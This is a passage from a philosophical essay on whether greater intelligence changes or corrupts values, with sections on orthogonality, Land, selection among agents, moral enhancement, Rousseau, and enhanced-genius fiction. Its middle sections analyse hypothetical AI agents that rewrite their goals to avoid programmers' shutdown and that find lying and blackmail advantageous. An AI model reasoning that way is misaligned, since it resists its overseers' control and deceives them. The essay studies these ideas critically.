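| Second villager | 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 | (1/2 × 4) − (1/2 × 1.5) = 1.25 |

The first villager doubts spirits more than the second does but cares more about pleasing them. Both will leave the offering. If they see the same new evidence against spirits, they will stop at the same point, because the evidence changes both sets of odds by the same factor. We therefore cannot tell from their conduct how much of it comes from belief and how much from value. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency. The villagers might still differ in ways that examining their brains would reveal.

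*Logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, gives her a model of values that change without converging. Programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can't be proved or disproved. Their probabilities still shift as the system makes them consistent with its other beliefs, but they could end up anywhere. If values behave like this, enhancement would have changed what Greco and Reynolds each wanted, but they could still have ended up as enemies.

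Estimates of how much values change with intelligence differ widely. On a scale from 0 degrees (complete convergence) to 90 (complete independence), Taylor roughly guesses 3, while a commenter suspects about 60. Taylor admits that it isn't clear what her figure measures, so neither number is very useful as a prediction. Another commenter argues that the weaker orthogonality thesis still holds, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could have any coherent goal whose concepts closely match reality. That seems right, but it doesn't affect Taylor's argument about what is likely.

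Taylor says that obliqueness does not imply that moral realists are right or that superintelligent machines would be good. She compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, which a sensible pilot takes into account but which may not be going anywhere the passengers would like.

### Knowledge and values that evolved together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that knowledge and values were never separate in real minds. A bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated, so even this simple form of perception sorts conditions into good and bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Heylighen calls such mechanisms *vicarious selectors* because they reject a harmful action before natural selection eliminates the animal that takes it.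 More complex animals have many selectors, from pain to social norms, which often conflict.

Heylighen thinks that an artificial mind needs something similar because of the *frame problem*, which is that no mind can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. Ordinary life has no such limits on the number of moves or turns. Values make thinking manageable by focusing attention on what deserves it. An agent that tried to build a neutral model of the world and then score every possible plan by a single goal would never finish.

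This argument gives good reason to think that intelligence needs some values, but weaker reason to think that those values must be humane or even varied. Chess programs handle those 4 × 10^88 sequences by learning which positions are promising, and they judge promise only by the chance of winning. A fraudster is also very good at spotting what is relevant to his goal, such as signs that someone is lonely and has savings. Heylighen replies that a single fixed goal would make a general-purpose mind rigid, whereas competing values let people adapt, as when a hungry person eats freely and later remembers a diet. That may be true, but a mind can have many values and still be cruel. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive to dominate.

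His conclusion about present-day AI is nevertheless reassuring. Language models learn from human writing, which conveys knowledge and values together, so he thinks a model that designed a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. This relies on his claim that published texts are very unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft, but crime novels and histories are full of them. Even if he is right, the models would get their good values from human writers, not from their own intelligence.

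### Intelligence as its own end

The British philosopher Nick Land also denies that intelligence and values are separate, but his conclusion is much less comforting. Most writers on instrumental convergence treat survival, resources and the like as means to whatever an agent finally wants, but Land thinks they are the only real purposes. Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes his main reason: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."

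A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Parental love evolved because it helped genes spread, but parents love their children, including adopted ones, for their own sake. Land expects intelligence to become an end in the same way and to displace the others, because it improves every other means. He uses *will-to-think* to mean a desire for more intelligence that no longer serves any other goal.

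Land's premise does not support such a specific conclusion. If means regularly become ends, we should expect many different ends, and that is what we find. Curiosity became a love of mathematics in some people and a love of gossip or stamps in others. The premise explains well how an agent might acquire an odd final goal, which supports the independence view at least as much as it supports Land's.

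Pollack finds Land's account of where values came from plausible, but a value's origin does not settle whether anyone should keep it. He also objects that Land cannot know that there are no purposes beyond nature. Land dismisses human priorities such as loving one's neighbour as "monkey business", and Pollack answers that he is with the monkeys. He argues that even if there are no purposes beyond nature, he remains free to choose his own goals and has no obligation to prefer intelligence.

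Land also argues from a different version of Gandhi's pill, one that would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence and might also change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill would be self-defeating, because anyone who thinks through the decision is already trusting thought. But Gandhi can trust his thinking and still distrust an untested pill, just as a person who values sleep can refuse an unknown sedative. He could also look for a slower method that let him examine each change. The example of Greco, who took a fourth dose of hormone K without knowing what it would do to him, gives little reason to take the pill.

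If every objection to the will-to-think is treated as an exercise of it, no reason could ever count against it. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) makes a similar criticism of positions framed so that no reason can challenge them.

### Selection among competing agents

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, offers a better argument for Land's conclusion. Lumpenspace concedes that intelligence does not imply human morality, that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that no argument could persuade a mind that began with no assumptions. Lumpenspace also accepts that a fairly unintelligent system could do enormous damage, and does not expect humans and superintelligent machines to coexist peacefully. But lumpenspace still argues that agents whose goals favour intelligence,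 wide options and a better understanding of the world will tend to outcompete the rest.

Keeping a trivial goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changes. It has to go on valuing paperclips after discovering that it does so only because of an accident of training. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while its rivals accept them. Suppose, using invented figures, that these burdens hold its growth to 9 per cent a round while a rival grows at 10 per cent. If they start out equal, the rival will be about 2.5 times as large after 100 rounds and about 96 times as large after 500.

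But the disadvantage might be close to zero. A patient paperclip agent could put everything into research and growth, and make no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. Lumpenspace replies that this explains why such an agent would behave like its rivals for a while, but doesn't show that its motives would survive reflection, changes of concept and surprises. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to a rival that values intelligence. "Intelligence" is no easier to define in terms of atoms than "paperclip", so the rival must also keep translating its goal as its concepts change.

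Selection does not always favour intelligence either. A commenter points out that ants are very successful without it, and that swarms of simple programs that copied themselves using few resources and stole useful tricks might overwhelm a few brilliant agents. Lumpenspace answers that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Intelligence therefore helps in a struggle for control, but many lineages survive without taking part in one.

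Lumpenspace also cites human history, in which our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and their desire for status has led to rockets and abstract mathematics. So goals become more general as intelligence grows. But lumpenspace's examples also include people who ruin their lives over chess, and their obsession is hard to see as a step towards valuing intelligence above everything else.

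The hardest objection, as lumpenspace acknowledges, is that a mind with a trivial goal might need to win only once. If it gained a decisive lead, it could disable every rival and end the competition before its goal had held it back much. Lumpenspace replies that staying in control would still be extremely demanding. The winner would have to keep thinking in order to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants.

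This reply shows that the winner would have to remain intelligent, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip agent could spend most of its resources on protecting itself and the rest on paperclips. Before it won, any waste might have let a rival overtake it, but afterwards it would have no rivals. The selection argument therefore depends on competition lasting long enough to remove agents with trivial goals, and nobody knows whether it would.

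To lumpenspace's credit, the essay lists findings that would count against it:

- increasingly capable AI models keep the literal targets of their training through major changes in their concepts
- systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping their options open
- agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments
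- reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or in machines
- a single dominant agent locks in a trivial goal before selection can act.

Researchers could study the first four with systems much weaker than a superintelligence, but the fifth would come too late to be useful.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Competition could also lead an agent to change its own goals deliberately. Goal-content integrity gives most agents a reason to keep the goals they have, but Miller and his co-authors describe a large class of exceptions. They imagine a paperclip AI whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and lets them inspect the result. Suppose the unchanged AI has a 10 per cent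 chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips, and the changed one has a 95 per cent chance of surviving to make 500. The change raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 475, so it serves the original goal.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that should cover most cases in which an agent changes its own goal. The agent expects that changing its goal will serve the old one better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see what its goal is. How much it changes depends on its surroundings. An agent far stronger than all others has no reason to change, while one with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. Where many agents of similar strength compete and the slightly weaker ones die, each may have to give up nearly everything it originally wanted to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. Miller and colleagues present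 this as a counterexample only to the strong claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment.

A series of sensible changes can end very badly by the original standard. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker become allies, and each adopts the goal of making both. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. With invented quantities, the choices might look like this:

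| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the first agent's original goal | Score by the shared goal (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working separately | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Allied | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Allied, then at war | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Joining the third agent | 0 | 300 | 0 | 150 |

Each change is rational by the goals the agent has at the time, but the former paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips. It could have ruled out any later change that was bad by its original goal, but then its ally would have had less reason to trust it.

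These changes make an agent more trustworthy, but it only needs to be trustworthy towards those who can help or hurt it, so they are not necessarily moral progress. The same reasoning can also favour a taste for costly revenge, greater skill at blackmail, or a willingness to lie. Being willing to lie helps because an agent known to be incapable of lying gives away its weakness whenever it stays silent.

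Values can also change by accident. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines an "ignorant" agent, which judges the future by its present goals but does not realise that its actions could alter them, so it might change those goals without meaning to.

### Ends that keep moving

Suppose the man who stopped believing in spirits lives in a village where everyone else still believes in them. When he stops leaving rice, he departs from his culture's ends, and his neighbours call him impious, as his younger self would have done. If he decides that what matters is his family's prosperity, he sells the field. Further study may persuade him that favouring his own relatives is arbitrary, and he may then pay for strangers' children to go to school, or stop caring about anyone's children. If he was right about spirits, his knowledge has improved, but that does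 not show that any of his later goals is better than honouring the dead.

This kind of dissenter may keep changing his aims, unlike the abolitionist and the bandit, who each break with their society for a settled aim. His neighbours might come to terms with what he wants this year and find that he wants something else in ten years. Reynolds presents a similar problem for the people he intends to save. His aim depends on what he counts as a person and as harm, and he will probably keep revising both. Even someone who approves of his present aim has little reason to be confident about his later ones.

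A society's values may change too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) predicts that people would consider it a catastrophe if AI ran the world by values that humanity had outgrown. It proposes an AI that regularly redefines its goal to match current human values, whether or not its existing goal favours the change. This would keep the AI's values in line with society's, even if society moved back towards accepting slavery.

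Taylor advises accepting modest increases in intelligence while trying to limit how far one's values drift, without expecting one's present preferences to govern the distant future. This is more cautious than taking Land's pill, since a person can examine each small change before making the next. But she will judge each change by the values the earlier ones left her with, as the paperclip maker did when it joined an alliance against paperclips.

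## The case that greater intelligence without better motives does more harm

In one version of the harm view, intelligence magnifies the damage that existing motives do, as when a poisoner studies chemistry. In another, intelligence corrupts motives, so that someone who used to stop for injured strangers learns to justify walking past. Good enough motives would prevent harm from magnification, but corruption would be harder to deal with because thinking might change those motives. The standard in both versions is what people do to everyone affected, whether or not their culture approves.

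### A few people who could kill millions

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published an argument against *cognitive enhancement*, the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people think better, unless a great moral improvement accompanies it. They answered their critics in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). The argument has five steps:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
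2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
3. Only a tiny fraction of people may want to do this, but in a population of billions there will be some.
4. Nobody can yet improve human motives enough to prevent it.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and faster progress is worse still in that respect, until someone finds a way to improve motives.

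The conclusion gives one reason against faster progress, and the 2008 paper did not try to weigh it against the reasons in favour.

Persson and Savulescu do not think people have become more violent. They cite Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars killed about 100 million people, and would have killed two billion if they had been as deadly, relative to population, as the wars of a typical tribal society. But weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could end all life on Earth, and this twentyfold improvement in conduct does not make up for that.

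A hypothetical example shows how the harm done by a few people can outweigh the good done by many. Suppose that enhancing a million scientists leads each of them to save two extra lives, or two million in all. Ten of the scientists, or one in 100,000, want to kill on a huge scale, and enhancement gives each of the ten an extra 5 per cent chance of killing ten million people. The expected number of extra deaths is 10 × 0.05 × 10 million, or five million. On average, enhancement therefore causes three million more deaths than it prevents.

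Enhancing only kind people would not solve the problem either. Once they publish their discoveries, an unenhanced person with bad motives can use them.

### Whether harming is easier than helping

To support their first step, Persson and Savulescu pointed to the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within a few minutes. They wrote that people can almost never save 32 lives so quickly. The British philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls this absurd. He notes that in December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board. A government can also decide in minutes to buy vaccines that will save thousands. Harris thinks this comparison is fair even though vaccines took a long time to develop, because semi-automatic pistols did too.

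Persson and Savulescu reply that opportunities to kill arise more often than opportunities to save lives. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day, but few will ever be in a position to save as many, because a rescuer has to wait for a threat. People in rich countries seem to be an exception, since each could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective charities. Persson and Savulescu answer that this is possible only because the world is so unequal and because other people have already built the charities.

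This is a good reply, but Persson and Savulescu add a weaker one. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs every card to stay up but falls if any one is removed. So, they argue, someone who kills a child takes away her whole future, while someone who saves her supplies only one of the many things that future depends on. But they define a benefit as making someone better off than she would otherwise have been. If a lifeguard saves a drowning child and she lives for another seventy years, the lifeguard has by that definition given her seventy years, which is what a murderer would have taken.

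The same difficulty affects their argument about *Ultimate Harm*, their term for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They say that preventing such an act does less good than the act would do harm, since another disaster may come tomorrow. But if another disaster is likely, the world's expected future is shorter, so the act would also do less harm. Their remaining point is that extinction is permanent, so people who protect the world have to stop every attempt to destroy it.

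### When the defenders are cleverer too

Harris expects cognitive enhancement to be humanity's best means of self-defence. Cleverer scientists could develop antidotes to engineered diseases, and they could also deal with asteroids and natural epidemics, which better motives would not stop. The table adds these defenders, whom the invented example left out, and compares their effect with that of better motives.

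| | Lives saved by science | Expected deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten would-be killers, each with a 5% chance of killing 10 million | 2 million | 5 million | −3 million |
| Better defences cut each killer's chance to 1% | 2 million | 1 million | +1 million |
| Better motives leave only one would-be killer, with a 5% chance | 2 million | 0.5 million | +1.5 million |
| Ten would-be killers, each with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people | 2 million | about 765 million | about −763 million |

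So the argument can fail if enhancement also strengthens the people who prevent harm. Stopping four out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed is enough to make enhancement worthwhile if the weapons kill ten million people, but nowhere near enough if they kill everyone. In that case, each killer's chance of success would have to fall to about 1 in 40,000 before the benefits matched the expected deaths.

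Improving motives runs into the same problem, because even one would-be killer with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would mean 400 million expected deaths. Harris makes this point against Persson and Savulescu, who say that a very few malevolent people are enough to create an unacceptable risk but propose a remedy that would only reduce malevolence, not eliminate it. Both sides would need some way to keep a weapon that could kill everyone out of everyone's hands.

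How well defence keeps up depends on the weapon. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu gave the Ebola virus as an example of a threat that is hard to block, because the vaccine then available had worked only in monkeys, and only if given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved an Ebola vaccine for people in 2019. This is the sort of progress Harris has in mind, but it took eight years, and an attacker could have used the virus during that time.

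Harris also objects that while science waits for better motives, people will go on dying of diseases that faster research could have cured. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never recommended waiting, since they need science to find ways of improving motives, and they would like some of the research that cognitive enhancement makes possible to go towards this. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, use this point to criticize the 2008 argument further, because any delay to cognitive enhancement threatens to delay moral enhancement as well. However, Persson and Savulescu have also gone beyond their original claim, speculating that technological progress became bad on balance in the mid-twentieth century, when people first gained the means of causing Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

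Their argument has since come to depend less on malicious people. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) respond to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is fairly hopeful about the distant future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. They accept this, but argue that people favour themselves and their families, and so harm others to gain a benefit smaller than the harm, as a side effect, or by mistake. They add that complex things are easier to break than to maintain, so the accidental effects of powerful technology will usually be bad. The worst suffering is also more intense than the greatest pleasure, so a disaster can be worse than any success is good.

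Cleverer defenders are less useful against this kind of harm. The police can arrest a poisoner, but almost everyone, including the police, contributes to climate change. But people who cause harm by mistake might stop if they could predict the consequences, and Persson and Savulescu now say that cognitive enhancement may be necessary too. That brings them closer to Harris, though they still disagree with him about whether people who foresaw the harm would care enough to prevent it.

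### Knowing the good and being free to do wrong

Harris thinks moral improvement comes mainly from upbringing, education and a better understanding of cause and effect. Racial prejudice, for example, usually involves false beliefs about other groups and careless generalisation from a few cases, and clear thinking can correct both. This makes it different from a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. He credits education, public disapproval and the law with a dramatic fall in racism over the last hundred years.

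Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps but doubt that it is enough. Someone may know that racism rests on falsehoods and still feel hostile to foreigners. They suspect that such hostility often lies hidden until resources run short, and they mention the killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Some dangerous desires involve no false belief, such as a sexual desire for children, which hormone treatment reduces but argument does not. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. This admission damages his case, because knowing better what is right will not help people who already know it and fail to do it.

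As a remedy, Persson and Savulescu propose *moral bioenhancement*, drugs or genetic treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they held that if anyone ever developed a safe and effective treatment, it should be compulsory. Harris doubts that any treatment could be precise enough. A drug that weakened all strong aversions might cure a bigot of his hatred, but it might also stop a mother from hating the man who tortured her son, and morality may depend on feelings like hers.

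It may also be hard to say which treatments are moral and which are cognitive. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue that the two kinds are so closely connected that it would be better to assess each treatment without classifying it as one or the other. Persson and Savulescu, for example, describe empathy as the ability to imagine vividly what it is like to be someone else, which is partly an intellectual skill. They add that altruism also requires concern for how the other person feels.

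Harris's other objection is about freedom. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that good conduct has no moral worth unless the person could have chosen otherwise. A treatment that made it impossible to do wrong would therefore abolish virtue along with vice. Harris hopes he would not give up freedom even to survive.

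Persson and Savulescu answer that a treatment that causes people to act well more often would not make them less free. If people can be free even though prior causes determine what they do, the treatment takes nothing away. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment could fully determine them, and people would keep whatever freedom they had. A kind woman who could not bring herself to torture a child is no less free than a man who sometimes gives in to the temptation.

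This works for a treatment that gives people better reasons for acting, but it does not show that forcing the treatment on them would leave them free. Making it voluntary would respect their freedom, but the people most likely to refuse would be the ones who wanted to kill. *Enharrisment*, a later reply to Harris, separates moral enhancement from interventions that promote good behaviour by undermining freedom, such as the God Machine, an imagined device that would step in whenever someone was about to do something gravely wrong. The reply does not count the machine as moral enhancement, but allows that it might be justified, since freedom is only one value among several. In Chiang's story, Reynolds seems to reason similarly when he rebuilds dangerous minds so that they have only limited intentions.

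### The philosopher at the window

Harris trusts reasoning to improve people, but Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) that it usually makes them worse. He imagines human beings before society as having two basic drives, self-preservation and pity. Pity is a reluctance to see any creature like themselves suffer, and they feel it before they reflect. He thinks animals show signs of it too, as when a horse avoids stepping on a living body.

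Rousseau argues that reason produces *amour propre*, a concern with how one compares with other people, and that reflection strengthens it. People start to think of themselves as separate from whoever is suffering. His example is a philosopher who hears someone being murdered under his window. He puts his hands over his ears and argues with himself briefly, until he no longer identifies with the victim. "Perish if you wish; I am safe," he says in secret. Rousseau adds that when a fight breaks out in the street, the prudent man leaves while the market women pull the fighters apart.

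Rousseau offered this as a thought experiment, and it is not evidence that educated people are less kind. But it does describe a process, and we can ask whether that process changes what the philosopher wants. The philosopher feels pity when he hears the cries, or he would have nothing to argue himself out of. He also wants to stay safe and comfortable, and his reasoning lets that desire override his pity. Rousseau also mentions Alexander of Pherae, a Greek tyrant who stayed away from tragedies for fear that people would see him weep, yet listened unmoved to the citizens he was having killed. Alexander could still pity fictional Trojans, so he had not lost his capacity for pity, but it did not restrain him when his power was at stake. The prudent man may simply know that people who try to break up fights can get stabbed.

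*Amour propre* is better evidence of corruption, because it is a new motive. Someone who wants to be superior to her neighbours has a reason to be pleased when they fail, which a person who wanted only food and shelter would not have. But intelligence does not produce this motive on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, people in Rousseau's account begin comparing themselves when they live in small settlements and compete for partners, and the comparison becomes seriously harmful only when some own land and others have to work for them. Some recent interpreters think that *amour propre* could take a benign form in a society that gave everyone equal respect.

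Rousseau does not always oppose reflection. In the *Discourse*, he allows that Socrates and minds like his might acquire virtue through reason, though he adds that humanity would have died out long ago if its survival had depended on people doing so. In *Essai sur l'origine des langues*, he argues that pity would remain inactive without imagination. To suffer with someone, we must know that he is suffering and what we have in common with him, which takes a good deal of knowledge. Rousseau says the earliest people loved their families and attacked strangers because they had the idea of a father or a brother but not of a human being. In his view, a person who had never reflected could not be merciful, just or compassionate, nor could he be wicked or vindictive.

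Erőss (2025), in *Ignorance as Lack of Imagination (of the other) in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's Philosophy*, takes the two works together to mean that imagination makes pity possible and abstract reasoning reduces it. A more intelligent person would probably be better at both, since imagining what another person feels is a kind of prediction, and Rousseau's theory gives no way to tell which would grow faster. At most, it supports the claim that reflection gives people a new capacity for both compassion and cruelty, and that unequal societies tend to bring out the cruelty.

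### Finding reasons for what one already wants

The philosopher at the window is *rationalising*: looking for reasons to support a conclusion he favours from some other motive. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that this is common in ordinary people's moral thinking and probably pervasive in professional philosophers' too. In a blog post with Schwitzgebel, Ellis (2018) argues that intelligence and academic expertise give little protection against rationalising and may even make people more prone to it. They compare it to crime, which requires a motive and an opportunity, and moral questions provide plenty of both. A landlord who wonders whether high rents are unjust has a motive to rationalise because he has money at stake, and an opportunity because no experiment will prove him wrong.

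Experiments on biased reasoning bear on whether this is true of clever people in general, but the philosophical argument depends only on a simple mechanism. Suppose the landlord keeps inventing excuses until one satisfies him, and each has a 1 in 5 chance of doing so. If he can think of three excuses, the chance that at least one satisfies him is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 per cent. If he were cleverer and could think of ten, it would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

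However, a cleverer landlord should also be better at seeing through bad excuses. If each excuse had only a 1 in 20 chance of satisfying him, ten would give him a 40 per cent chance of finding one that did, which is lower than when he was less intelligent. The argument therefore assumes that intelligence improves people's ability to invent excuses more than their ability to criticise them. That is plausible when people want an excuse to work, because they have a reason to stop criticising it, but less plausible when they have to defend it to equally clever people who want it to fail.

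Rationalising can also be useful. According to *Rationalization is rational* (2022), much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and other processes that do not involve reasoning. These processes may still contain true beliefs and useful desires. The reasons people invent afterwards for what they did are fictional, but they can reveal this information. For example, a woman who avoids a new colleague without thinking about it might later tell herself that he seems dishonest. That was not why she avoided him, but the idea may lead her to notice that his stories do not match. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalising has some benefits, but think that people would reason better overall if they did less of it.

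None of this shows that intelligence gives people worse motives. The landlord wanted money before he looked for an excuse, and he needed the excuse only because he had a conscience. A clever excuse removed that restraint, so intelligence again magnified the effect of a motive he already had. The remedy is more difficult here, though, because strengthening his conscience would also give him more reason to look for a way round it.

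Over time, the difference between losing a restraint and acquiring a worse motive can disappear. Someone who argues away his pity every day may eventually stop feeling any. His excuses can also affect other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rousseau's view that philosophy can support legal codes which the powerful use to license violence while deadening their compassion. Suppose a slave merchant is troubled by what he sees on his ships, and writes a scholarly book arguing that captives taken in war may lawfully be sold. If the book persuades his country, his grandson will learn its argument at school as part of an ordinary moral education, and may then trade in slaves without the guilt that the merchant had to suppress.

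## Stories of enhanced people who break with their culture

The slave merchant's grandson does harm by accepting what his society teaches. Several science fiction writers have imagined people so much more intelligent than their neighbours that they accept very little of it. HILOBROW's *SEMIOPUNK (3)* (2023) traces a line of these stories from J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) through Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (1959, expanded into a novel in 1966) and Thomas M. Disch's *Camp Concentration* (1968) to "Understand".

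In all of these stories a brilliant character comes into conflict with ordinary people, but this alone does not show that intelligence caused the conflict. Intelligence does little to explain the character's behaviour if someone of ordinary intelligence would have behaved in much the same way after the same treatment. Society's intolerance is another possible cause, but not if the character would have done the same harm in a more tolerant society.

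### The child in the library

*The Hampdenshire Wonder* is generally considered the first fiction about superhuman intelligence, according to Literary Hub's *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* (2025), which comes from Chiang's introduction to a new edition. In the extracts that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Chiang explains why nobody wrote such a book much earlier. Europeans had long ranked humans on a fixed scale, above the animals and below the angels. Only after Darwin could a writer easily imagine a being that was more than human but not supernatural, and psychologists had only recently begun trying to measure intelligence.

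Victor Stott's father is a famous cricketer whose career has ended in injury. He wants a son with no habits, whom he can train as a bowler from birth. Instead he gets a bald child with an enormous head, who seldom speaks and whose stare makes adults feel like schoolchildren. One evening Victor sits in his father's armchair. His father cannot bring himself to lift him out, and leaves home for good.

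When Victor is four, he tells the rector, Percy Crashaw, that his teaching about God is untrue. Crashaw wants a magistrate to help him get the boy certified as an idiot and sent to an asylum. The magistrate, a rich anthropologist named Henry Challis, lets Victor use his library instead. Victor reads a multivolume dictionary in two days and the *Encyclopædia Britannica* in three weeks, then dismisses it all as an elementary "disjunctive patchwork". He spends six hours explaining his own theory of life, but Challis and his secretary understand very little of it. Afterwards Victor asks whether there is anyone else like him, and whether these books are all there is.

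Victor wants to understand, but it is hard to say what else he wants. Before he agrees to read anything, he asks whether books will teach him what he is. He rejects his neighbours' beliefs and ignores their manners, but he doesn't try to convert them. The narrator, who spends a summer walking with him, finds him completely free of conceit and ambition, because he has no equals to compare himself with. Rousseau would have said he lacked *amour propre*, the self-regard that depends on comparison with others.

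Challis thinks Victor suffers from "absolute spiritual blindness". In his view, Victor has a mathematician's imagination but not a poet's, and sees people as geese and hens to be scared away. Some of Victor's behavior supports this. His mother stands at the library window for hours watching him, and he never shows that he knows she is there. He tolerates the narrator mainly because the narrator can keep away Harrison, a disabled boy who wants to play with Victor.

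But the full text, on Project Gutenberg, also contains evidence that Challis exaggerates. When Harrison crawls towards them on a hillside, Victor tells the narrator to let him be, and has him sent away only after Harrison tries to touch him. When Crashaw wants to force Victor into the village school to learn respect for authority, Challis explains to the boy that people do not live by logic and asks him to answer some examiners' questions. Victor nods and answers them. Few people try to explain human weakness to Victor, but he can make allowances for it when somebody does.

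The examination shows how little the village can tolerate. A grocer on the education committee asks how old Jesus was when he began his ministry. Victor answers that it is uncertain, which the grocer takes for ignorance. When Victor defends his answer by citing the Greek text of Luke's Gospel, the grocer decides it is blasphemy and votes to send him to school.

Chiang calls the novel a work of horror because Victor terrifies educated people as well as superstitious ones. After the six-hour talk, Challis goes abroad for months and tries to forget what he heard. He later explains that people enjoy solving problems and lose interest once they have solved them, so perfect knowledge would be a kind of death. Chiang calls this idea "cognitive heat death". He does not believe it, doubts that any scientist does, and finds it surprisingly anti-intellectual.

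Victor's own words also count against it. When the narrator asks him to explain his life, he replies that he can't because there are no data, so even he has something left to find out. It is Challis who dreads a world without mysteries, and the narrator says that Challis valued his comfort and freedom more than knowledge. The narrator compares Challis to a cricket captain who wanted to bar Victor's father from playing because bowling that good would mean the end of cricket.

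Victor is seven when searchers find his body in a pond, pressed down into the mud. The jury calls it an accident, but the narrator is sure that somebody held Victor under. He hopes it was Harrison, who might have done it in play, but hints that it was Crashaw. Victor's mother goes insane and dies in an asylum. The worst thing Victor does is bring the narrator close to a breakdown by being so hard to understand.

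HILOBROW's *THE HAMPDENSHIRE WONDER* (2025) quotes the novelist John Kessel, who asks whether Victor is a threat or a victim. William Shaw, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, thinks the real horror is parental neglect, since Victor's father wants a child to continue his fame and abandons the one he gets. Neglect explains some of Victor's loneliness, but his mother is devoted to him, and his father's absence did not make the rector hate him. Beresford gives Victor a defect, indifference to the people who look after him, but it is a much smaller fault than drowning a child.

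### A superman and his biographer

Stapledon refers to Victor Stott in *Odd John*, whose own prodigy, John Wainwright, is far more dangerous. John does not walk until he is six. Before he is ten he commits several burglaries and kills a policeman who catches him. As a youth he finds other "supernormals" by telepathy and sails with some of them to the South Pacific to found a colony. According to Black Gate's *Let's Found a New Species*, they kill the crew of a boat they had set out to rescue, and they induce the people of a remote island to commit mass suicide so that the colonists can live there.

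John does not think the morality of *Homo sapiens* applies to him, and he tells the narrator he has no interest in helping humanity. But the colonists have serious aims of their own. Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (3)*, mentions their experiments with telepathy, free love, "intelligent worship" and "individualistic communism". Kratz (2019), in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*, describes the colony's purpose as spiritual perfection, away from human interference.

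A survey ship discovers the island, and six Great Powers send warships to seize John. The colonists use mental powers to drive off these ships and then a force of mercenaries. Finally they destroy the island and themselves, which Kratz interprets as a refusal to wage war. That refusal is strange, since they killed a whole population to get the island. They may only have thought that a long war would ruin them for their spiritual work, which fits better with everything else John does than the possibility that they had learned to value ordinary lives.

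The governments' attack cannot explain the killings of the policeman, the sailors and the islanders, who were all dead before any warship came. John was lonely and had reason to fear what the authorities would do to him, but a burglar of ordinary intelligence who kills a policeman to avoid arrest has the same reason.

#### Whether to trust the narrator

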